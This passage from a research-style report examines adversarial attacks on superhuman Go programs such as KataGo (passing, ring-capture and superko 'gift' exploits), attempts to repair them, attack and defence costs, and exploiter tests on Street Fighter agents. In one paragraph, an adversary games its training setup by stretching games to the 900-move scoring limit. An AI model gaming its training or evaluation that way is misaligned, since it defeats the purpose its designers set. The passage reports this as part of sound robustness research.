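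Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim gets more computation per move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the victim improves against a copy of itself with a fixed budget. As a rough illustration, the AlphaZero replica's win rate against approximate best response rose from 10% without search to 35% with 800 visits, whereas one would expect the replica with 800 visits to win almost every game against a copy that does not search.

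An agent can do well on one standard and badly on the others. Tseng and colleagues found that more search protected some Go programs fairly well against certain adversaries, but these adversaries took little compute to train, and an amateur could have avoided their traps.

### What fifty games without a loss can prove

Suppose a victim plays an adversary 50 times and never loses. If its true loss rate is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)<sup>50</sup>. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a win rate, includes every q for which this probability is at least 2.5%. The highest such value for n games without a loss is

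q<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.025<sup>1/n</sup>

| Games without a loss | Highest loss rate in the interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 368 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

After 50 games without a loss, the victim might still lose about one game in 14 to this adversary. This estimate assumes that the games are independent. If both programs always choose the same move in the same position, all 50 games from the empty board may be identical.

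More games narrow the interval for this adversary's win rate, but they don't show how the agent would do against an adversary that nobody has trained yet. After KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, Wang and colleagues' original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new versions, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits per move.

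## How simple strategies beat superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues found two ways to beat KataGo, and a beginner can understand both. In the first, KataGo ends the game too early. In the second, it lets its opponent capture a large ring of its stones.

### The rules of Go and the strength of KataGo

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an opposing group, that group comes off the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for every stone they have on the board and for every empty point in their territory, the areas that only their stones surround.

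Players rarely capture a group that can no longer escape, which they call dead. After a game between people, both sides agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The experiments used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computers can apply without this agreement. These rules count a stone as alive unless it lies in an area that a simple algorithm can prove safe for the opponent.

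KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. They estimate that its network plays like a weak professional without search and that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimate its rating is more than 600 Elo points above the best human player's, which would mean winning about 97% of games against that player.

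### The passing attack

In the first attack, the adversary secures one corner of the board and scatters a few stones over the rest. KataGo surrounds everything outside that corner. Eventually KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends.

Suppose the adversary's corner covers 100 of the 361 points. The rest of the board has 70 KataGo stones, six scattered adversary stones and 185 empty points. People would remove the six dead stones and score the game 261 to 100 for KataGo. Under the computer rules the six stones stay, so the 185 empty points border both colours and count for neither player. The adversary wins 106 to 70. KataGo could have won easily by capturing the six stones before it passed.

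The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search. Training it took about 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points, but one move later it lost by about 86.

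A little search by KataGo stopped this attack. At 8 visits per move the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and at 32 visits it could no longer win. An adversary that also simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

KataGo lost these games by passing too early, and this was a real misjudgment rather than a scoring technicality, because its network receives the scoring rules as an input and no other set of rules was more common in its training. Some people suggested that KataGo passed early because its developers had designed it to behave like a human player, but Wang and colleagues say they had switched off all such features. Still, a mistake about when to stop is weak evidence of how well KataGo handles a fight.

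Wang and colleagues blocked the attack by changing KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal move left outside its own permanently safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The defended KataGo played almost as well as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits.

The change also created a new weakness. In a situation called seki, two opposing groups stand so close together that whoever moves first between them loses stones. The right choice is to leave the area alone and to pass if nothing else remains to be played. The defended KataGo was not allowed to pass, so it had to play there. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the defended version would have lost by 25.5. Wang and colleagues discovered the problem when another of their adversaries, which lost to the original KataGo,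 beat the defended version by repeatedly setting up seki.

### The cyclic attack

Repeating the full attack against the defended KataGo produced an adversary with a different strategy, which also works on the original KataGo. This adversary wins by capturing a group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed ring. The diagram shows a very simple example, where X marks KataGo's stones, O marks the adversary's, and A and B are empty points.

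```
O O O O O O O
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O B O X A
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
O O O O O O O
```

KataGo's ring of 16 stones has one liberty left, at A. The adversary's eight stones inside the ring also have one, at B. On its turn, KataGo can capture the inner stones by playing at B, which gives the ring plenty of new liberties. If KataGo plays elsewhere, the adversary plays at A and captures all 16 stones.

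In a real game the ring is larger and the danger develops over many more moves. The attack has four steps:

1. The adversary places a small group in one part of the board, where KataGo can surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary makes the capture unavoidable before KataGo defends, then fills the ring's remaining liberties.

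A Go expert among the researchers analysed a typical game in which KataGo used 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning exceeded 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build the inner group, which a human player would consider dead. It placed its other stones near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. The encirclement started at move 74 and took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and could not recover in the remaining 109 moves.

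The table gives results for the adversary, which used 600 visits per move throughout. Its network uses about a fiftieth as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
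| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is the least certain because it comes from only 50 games, which gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 84%. To finish these games in a reasonable time, KataGo ran 1,024 search threads at once, which makes a search of a given size somewhat weaker. But a search of 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so few users could wait for a longer one.

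Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and much of that went into the last few percentage points of its win rate. An earlier version that had used 7.6% already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits, and one that had used 4.7% won 65%.

About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was beating KataGo playing without search. It did so by surrounding large groups, only some of which were rings, while leaving many of its own nearby stones open to capture. This almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Soon afterwards the adversary switched mainly to rings, but it struggled against search until near the end of training, when it learned to set traps further ahead.

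### Why more search is not enough

Search can correct the network's mistake if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. The same Go expert selected ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. Its opponent in these games was an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits.

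The final adversary's threat was harder to find by searching ahead. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came on average about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in a sample of games where KataGo had searched less. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations to examine, and until the search reaches the capture, it relies on a network that rates the ring as safe. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and had it search each one with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

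### What KataGo's network gets wrong

For most of a losing game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%. It then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swings between winning and losing before it settles. The adversary's estimate changes much more slowly and is less confident.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the layer before. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the score, the safety of any group or the best next move, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

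The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 of roughly 40. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (maps with one number for each point) differed over the whole board. The difference did not appear in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the changed stone had no effect on it. The same channels had also changed in a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions.

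This is good evidence that these channels respond to rings, but it comes from a handful of positions and does not show that the channels cause the mistake. In other measurements, the older and newer networks diverged from around layer 21, so the error may begin earlier. A stronger test would be to alter the channels directly and see whether KataGo's evaluation improves.

Wu has suggested that the network may count the same liberty more than once. The network passes information between neighbouring points, a little further with each layer, so information about a liberty can travel all the way round a ring and return to where it started. If the network then counts that liberty again, it will evaluate the ring as safer than it is. The ring in the diagram has only one liberty, but the network might evaluate it as if it had several. This would explain why breaking the ring changes the evaluation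 so much. However, KataGo also receives liberty counts from a hand-written algorithm, so a simple miscount is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Whatever caused the error, self-play had done little to correct it, because large rings are very uncommon in normal play and KataGo's self-play opponent had the same blind spot. Many professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

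### From KataGo to other programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's moves, but Wang and colleagues also tried it without further training on two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary plays like a beginner, and an earlier ELF OpenGo network had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

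People can carry out the attack much more reliably. The Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and used the same strategy without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

In further games, the expert gave the KGS program a handicap, which in Go means extra stones placed on the board for the weaker player before the game starts. The expert won with the program receiving three, five and even nine stones. A human professional with nine extra stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

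Other players have since repeated the attack on several programs, including ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is not limited to one KataGo network. An attacker can also study a freely available program and use what they learn against one that is not available. The human attackers probably did better against Leela Zero than the adversary did because they understood the plan and could adapt it, while the adversary kept predicting the replies KataGo would make.

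### Cycles among very strong players

A Go novice on the research team beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The results therefore form a cycle in which the adversary beats the superhuman KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and even a novice can beat the adversary.

Such a cycle could not exist in the idealised layers of Czarnecki and colleagues. Their broader hypothesis that cycles shrink near the top is harder to refute, because it concerns how many strong strategies form cycles with one another, and the adversary is not a strong player. KataGo is also arguably further from the top than its rating suggests, since a perfect player would never lose a ring in this way.

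Neither defence helps a developer much. Ratings come from games against ordinary opponents, and they predict results against other players only if strength is roughly transitive. If KataGo were rated 3,000 Elo points above the adversary based on such games, the rating formula would give the adversary about one win in 30 million games. In fact, the adversary wins nearly all its games against KataGo.

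The cycle also weakens the case for training a strong agent against a small pool of opponents. That case depends on the agent having nothing left to learn from weaker strategies, but KataGo still needed to learn from one that loses to beginners.

### Shin Jin-seo's victory in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. His achievement was different from that of the expert in the cyclic experiments, but that expert had beaten KataGo without a handicap at least three years earlier.

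Shin started each game with two extra stones. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that this handicap and a time advantage were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance. According to the *Yangcheng Evening News* report *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), Shin had five hours per game plus extra time at the end, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four graphics cards and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin was still not the favourite, since in practice games against AI programs he had won with three extra stones but never with two.

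The match reports describe ordinary, very strong play:

- In game 1, KataGo's unusual opening upset Shin's preparation. A small mistake at move 90 forced him to attack a group in the centre. The attack failed, and he lost.
- In game 2, Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence called the Flying Dagger. The same newspaper's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that he wanted to fill much of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. He survived a difficult middle game, played the ending precisely and won by 4.5 points.
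- In game 3, he avoided large fights and concentrated on secure territory. An attack from move 80 built up a large area, and he won by 11.5 points, as the news site Guancha reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

Game 2 opened with the Flying Dagger, and Wang and colleagues list variations of it among the known difficulties of Go programs. KataGo's developers had dealt with this by adding a large collection of these variations to its training. Shin may have chosen the opening with this history in mind, but the report gives a different reason and mentions no blunder by KataGo in the opening.

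None of these reports mentions a captured ring, and the scores also suggest normal play. The reports put Shin's initial lead at about 17 points in game 2 and 18.5 in game 3. His winning margins were smaller, so KataGo gained roughly 12 points on him in one game and 7 in the other. Shin won because he gave up less than the handicap was worth. He said he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to Edaily's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026).

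### Ke Jie on winning by playing badly

A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who had lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, told viewers of a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing dumb, according to Sanyan Caijing's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He called this a bug in the programs and said that winning this way did not take real strength. He credited researchers who had set a very weak AI against a strong one, and said that the method could work even if the player gave the program nine stones.

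Ke did not name the cyclic attack in these remarks, but the weak AI and the nine stones match it closely. He described the method as playing chaotically until the program, following along, wears itself out. Taken literally, this is misleading, because the attack follows a plan even though its moves look senseless. Wang and colleagues also tested opponents that played random legal moves, and these did badly once KataGo used just four visits per move.

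Ke also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug. This is plausible because the attack works on several programs built on similar principles, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on AlphaGo.

Shin's win and the wins Ke described measure different things. Shin needed two extra stones and a lifetime of skill, and he would also beat nearly every human KataGo beats. His win roughly shows how far KataGo is ahead of the best human under those time limits. KataGo would probably have won if it had been given more time per move or if Shin's handicap had been smaller.

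The cyclic attack worked even when the program had nine extra stones, and KataGo still lost most of its games to it at 10 million visits per move. One can infer almost nothing about the attacker's general strength from this success. Shin's match does not show whether the 2026 version of KataGo still has this blind spot, because he did not try to exploit it.

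## Repairing a blind spot after it is found

Researchers have tried three repairs on Go programs: adding ring positions to self-play, alternating attack and defence over nine rounds, and switching to a different type of neural network. Every repaired program almost always beat the original cyclic adversary, but each lost to a new adversary trained against it. Compute in this section is given in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of work by a V100, an older data-centre graphics processor.

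### Starting self-play from ring positions

KataGo's developers began the first repair in December 2022. They started 0.08% of self-play games from handwritten positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides, and when one side captured a ring that the network had rated as safe, training on the result corrected the network's estimate. Online players then found other ring shapes that KataGo misjudged. As the developers added these, the share of games started from such positions rose to a few tenths of a percent. The developers kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

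The repair worked against the original adversary, which won 119 of 2,050 games (5.8%) against the May 2023 network even when KataGo used only 11 visits. Wang and colleagues needed another 1,155 GPU-days of training to bring the adversary back to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 17.5%, though that figure comes from only 40 games. The retrained adversary still captured rings, in a slightly different way.

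Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on the December 2023 network, which had received about three times as much training on ring positions. After a further 1,098 GPU-days, a new version of the adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original adversary had used many shapes. Tseng and colleagues suspect the repair reduced the number of shapes that still worked.

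In February 2024 the developers added positions from this adversary's games to the training data. By May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train the May 2024 network. The new adversary's win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

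The repair also made the attack harder for a human expert. The Go player who had won 14 of 15 games against an unrepaired KataGo needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with the narrow version of the attack, even at 512 visits. But with the larger ring, the expert beat the same network on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings. They took an early copy of the original adversary, from before it settled on rings, and trained it for 1,697 GPU-days against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

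The trick depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. It goes as follows:

1. KataGo adds a second stone to a lone stone that has few liberties left.
2. The adversary captures both stones by playing a single stone.
3. KataGo needs to capture that stone in return, but this would restore the board to how it was before step 1, so superko forbids it.
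4. The adversary uses the extra time to rescue a group that had been dead.

KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without those rules.

The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, although Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network becomes superhuman at roughly 64. Its win rate fell sharply beyond 1,024 visits. A ring can be lost long before it is captured, but the loss from a gift always follows within a few moves, so a longer search finds it. The Go expert could carry out the attack when KataGo used one visit, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512.

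The developers also added positions from this attack in February 2024, and the gift adversary then won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues did not report training a second gift adversary against that network, so it is unclear whether this repair generalised better than the one for rings. Older KataGo networks also misevaluate the gift positions, which suggests that training on rings did not cause the weakness.

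The adversary spent part of its training exploiting the set-up instead of KataGo. It learned to drag out games until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the training program scored the unfinished board. At one point 59% of games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues stopped this by counting these games as losses and then penalizing them more than ordinary losses.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

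KataGo's developers had waited for new attacks to appear before adding positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process, hoping that the adversary would eventually run out of attacks. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the cyclic adversary that beats it, and repeated three steps:

1. Freeze the adversary and train the victim on a mixture of games, 18% against the adversary and 82% in self-play.
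2. Freeze the victim once its win rate against the adversary stops rising.
3. Train the adversary against the new victim until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or reaches a compute limit.

The self-play games were meant to preserve the victim's general strength. They supplied about 90% of its training data, because the victim learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves in games against the adversary. In trial runs, a share of 80% or less often weakened its normal play, while 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary.

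Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversary plays very badly by ordinary standards. In the first round, the win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 did not raise it to the 100% that the researchers wanted.

Both sides improved instead of cycling as self-play does in rock-paper-scissors, but the victim never got far enough ahead to be safe. With at least 16 visits, each victim typically beat the latest adversary and all the earlier ones. The victims' training data still included games from every previous round, which probably kept them from forgetting. The adversaries could also beat earlier victims.

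The final victim beat every earlier adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained a ninth adversary against it, which won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the adversary had never trained against a victim using more than 512. All nine adversaries captured rings. Their attacks differed mainly in the stones inside the ring, where one adversary built a very large group and the last one built a small diamond. A person who knew how to stop one attack could stop them all by capturing the inner group in time.

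The ninth adversary had an advantage over an outside attacker, since it had learned from all the previous victims. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries that had access only to the final victim:

- One started from the early copy of the original adversary and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its total training, including that copy, took less than 5% as much computation as the victim's. It leaves many of its own stones open to capture and then threatens to cut the ring. The victim protects the connection by filling the ring's last liberty, when it could have captured some of the exposed stones.
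- The other started from the finished cyclic adversary and won 91% at 512 visits after another 211 GPU-days. It usually passes on its first few moves before it sets up a ring.

Both adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than the victim, but they did not win just by searching more, since they still won more than half of their games with only 64 visits.

Against a victim with 4,096 visits, however, they won only 4% and 5% of their games. The nine rounds therefore did protect against a new attacker when the victim searched for longer, though it is difficult to say how much. Both training runs had stalled, but the original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly learned to beat KataGo at high visit counts.

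The repair made the victim somewhat weaker in general play. At 4,096 visits, it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from and lost 66% of their games, though it remained clearly superhuman.

### Replacing the convolutional network

All these programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which works for ordinary groups but fails on large ones. For example, he thought it might count a ring's liberties twice. The convolutional design itself could cause such an error, in which case training on more positions might only shift it to other positions.

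Tseng and colleagues tested this hypothesis by training a Go program with a vision transformer. This type of network divides the board into patches of 2×2 points and learns which patches are relevant to one another, so every layer can combine information from the whole board. If convolution caused the blind spot, the transformer should not have it.

The agent trained from random weights on its own self-play games for 563 GPU-days. It is estimated to play at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits and at a superhuman level with 65,536. It also won two of three games against human professionals.

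The transformer developed the same blind spot. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The Go expert also beat the transformer by hand with a ring, and found this the easiest of the new attacks.

In one test position on an 11×11 board, Black was winning because White's ring was in danger, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

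The 16-layer transformer might have been too shallow to follow a large ring, but a few more layers would probably not have helped, because it also lost to the adversary on 13×13 boards, where rings have less room. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite work on ResTNet, a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, which handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

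For comparison, they trained a small convolutional network in the same way. It also lost to the adversary that had trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary exploited was not specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and they generally became more vulnerable as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, which is slight evidence in favour of transformers.

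The blind spot can therefore occur without convolution, though convolution may make it worse. KataGo's network was also never purely local. Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026, that one of his first changes to the AlphaZero design let the network collect information from the whole board in a single layer.

### Why self-play missed the rings

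Convolution is not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation because the vulnerable programs all trained that way. In self-play, both sides wrongly rate rings as safe, so neither has much reason to attack one. Rings that should have been lost then survive, which seems to confirm that they are safe. An opponent that judged groups differently might have attacked them.

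The transformer had another weakness that fits this explanation. KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from positions that seldom arise otherwise, including variations of the Flying Dagger opening. The transformer trained without these positions because the researchers did not have access to them. One of the professionals played the Flying Dagger against it, gained a large early lead and won. KataGo, which uses a different type of network, had also misplayed this opening before its developers added those variations to its self-play.

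A lack of examples explains how the error arose, but not why it keeps returning after KataGo has trained on so many rings. Wu thinks the network also relies on rules of thumb that fail for rings. One concerns eyes, the empty points that a group surrounds. A group with two real eyes cannot be captured, but an eye is false if the opponent can force the group to fill it. An eye in the middle of the board is usually false when the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it.

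Rings are an exception to this rule. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a ring has two eyes that look false, but they work as real ones and the group survives. Beginners also get this wrong, but Wu says people usually learn the idea quickly once someone explains it. Neural networks seem to need examples of many separate variations. In Go Magic's interview, Wu lists some features that vary between capturing races, such as the number of liberties, the size of the eyes and the number of groups. Every combination may need its own examples.

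This suggests that deep learning in general may also be a cause. The experiments cannot separate its effect from that of self-play, because every program that Tseng and colleagues attacked learned through both. The transformer also used KataGo's input features and output layers, which may contribute as well. To test the role of self-play, researchers could train the same network against more varied opponents, with no hand-written ring positions, and then attack it. If it still lost to rings, self-play would be a less convincing explanation.

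### What attacks and repairs cost

The next table compares the computation used to train each adversary with the computation used to train its victim. Each adversary's total includes the training of any earlier adversary it was built on. The last column counts only the new training.

| Victim | New adversary | Win rate (victim's visits) | Total cost, as share of victim's training | New training only |
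|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned ring attack | 47% (4,096) | 13% | 4.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Narrow ring attack | 65% (4,096) | 13% | 3.3% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% (512) | 6% | 5.1% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring attack | 56% (65,536) | 9% | 0.7% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 42% (65,536) | 26% | 3.6% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Attack from the early copy | 81% (512) | 5% | 4.4% |
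| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned ring attack | 78% (65,536) | 467% | 73% |

The total includes the computation used to train the earlier adversary, and someone who already has that adversary does not need to repeat that training. The transformer is an exception because its training was so short that the original cyclic adversary alone had taken about four times as much computation.

Apart from the transformer, these figures make attacks look cheap. The costs within the nine-round procedure seem to point the other way:

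| Round | Training the victim (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| **Total** | **282** | **5,114** | |

Here the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. The two comparisons differ because the first measures an attack against all the computation that went into the victim, most of which was KataGo's original training, at some 21,700 GPU-days. The second measures it against the repair alone. A victim can learn to stop a known attack quickly, but to discover a new attack, an adversary has to play a very large number of games against a victim that uses search.

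A defender who wants to train against new attacks has to find them first, so this does not give the defender an advantage. Repairing the final victim took nine rounds of defence and eight rounds of attacks, about 4,400 GPU-days in all, in addition to the original cyclic adversary. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits used 1,401 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage. They also suggest looking for ways to train adversaries with less compute, which would let a defender train against many more of them.

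The last column of the table also shows that not all nine rounds produced a strong adversary. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary never got past 32 visits, and it did badly against its own victim when that victim searched more. Tseng and colleagues think it more likely that these adversaries got stuck refining a poor strategy than that their victims were unusually robust, because the ninth adversary later beat all three victims, even at high visit counts. If so, the next victim in each case trained against a weak opponent and may have learned little from it.

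### Poor generalisation or too little variety

These results may mean that the repairs do not generalise. The programs learned to handle the rings in their training data but lost to other rings that people consider no harder. Attacks also carried over between programs with different repairs. The ninth adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played. That network had been repaired by training on hand-written positions, while the program the adversary trained against had been repaired by training on live games.

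The other reading is that the repairs were too few and too alike. KataGo's developers devoted well under 1% of its self-play games to rings. The nine-round procedure used a single attack algorithm and trained each adversary from the one before, so it explored only a small part of the possible attacks. Its repairs still had some effect, since the final victim almost always beat both new adversaries at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computation to gain each percentage point of win rate against the repaired KataGo than against the original. They thought much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks take too much computation to be practical.

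The two readings are compatible. If a network generalises poorly from one ring to the next, it needs more examples, and the disagreement is about whether a developer could ever supply enough. If more examples are to work, attacks should need steadily more training as repairs accumulate, but this has not happened with KataGo so far. The attack on the May 2024 network needed about a quarter as much new training as the one on the December 2023 network and did better at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues attribute this partly to the earlier adversary's long curriculum and partly to chance, so two attacks are not enough to show a trend in either direction.

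The evidence that adversarial training generalises poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that it cannot work. Wu made a similar assessment in 2026, saying that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem was still unsolved because there are too many special cases.

No one appears to have published a test of an adversary trained against a KataGo network from after May 2024. KataGo began releasing a larger type of network that month. Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because that would have required changes to their software. According to a September 2026 update on KataGo's training site, the official run has since moved to transformers. These networks may be more robust than the small transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, but that experiment gives no reason to assume so from the architecture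 alone.

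## Checking whether leagues and populations resist new exploiters

The Go programs that lost when their ring-shaped groups were captured had learned by self-play, with some extra starting positions in KataGo's case. The nine-round repair by Tseng and colleagues was not a league either, because the victim faced a single line of adversaries, each trained from the one before. These defeats are weak evidence about leagues. AlphaStar's tests don't settle the question either, since most of the opponents had not trained to beat the finished agent. A direct test is to freeze an agent from a league or another population and train a new exploiter against it. Researchers have done this in a few smaller games.

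### Fresh exploiters in Street Fighter

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the test in the fighting game Street Fighter II, with the same character on both sides. They compared five training methods. In independent learning, two agents train against each other's current versions, and a "two-timescale" variant makes one of them learn much more slowly. The other three methods, fictitious self-play, PSRO and a league with AlphaStar's roles, keep pools of frozen policies. All five started from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent and used no human games.

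Li and colleagues then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. They trained the exploiter with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one update. Each method produced separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen, so the table gives two figures per cell.

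| Method | Training steps, millions | Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

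If we ignore draws, a 94% win rate means the agent's exploitability is at least 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. The league's agent was the hardest to exploit on the left, but on the right it did worse than the agents trained with PSRO and both forms of independent learning. Most of these differences are a few percentage points, with reported uncertainties of up to five points over three training runs.

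On the left, the league's agent was rated 600 Elo points above the one from independent learning, but exploiters had similar win rates against them, 94% against the league's agent and 96% against the other. The league had also trained for about 14 times as many steps. Li and colleagues conclude that league training and PSRO can improve robustness, which is fair when the comparison is with the starting policy. The results don't show that a league is harder to exploit than independent learning, which takes much less training.

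A human player could also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks, although the agents showed some sensible behaviour, such as blocking when attacked.

These agents were not very strong, so some of the exploiters' wins may reflect ordinary weakness instead of blind spots. On the right side, the built-in opponent was rated 1,541, higher than any trained agent. On the left, only the league's agent was rated above it.

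Testing a single agent per method may also have put the population methods at a disadvantage. Both fighters act at the same time, so a player probably has to randomise to be safe, and the guarantees for fictitious play and PSRO apply to a mixture of policies from the pool. An exploiter might have won less often if it had faced the whole mixture without knowing which policy it would meet. But a developer who releases one agent needs that agent to be robust, and none of the agents in this test was robust.

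### How much protection a larger population buys

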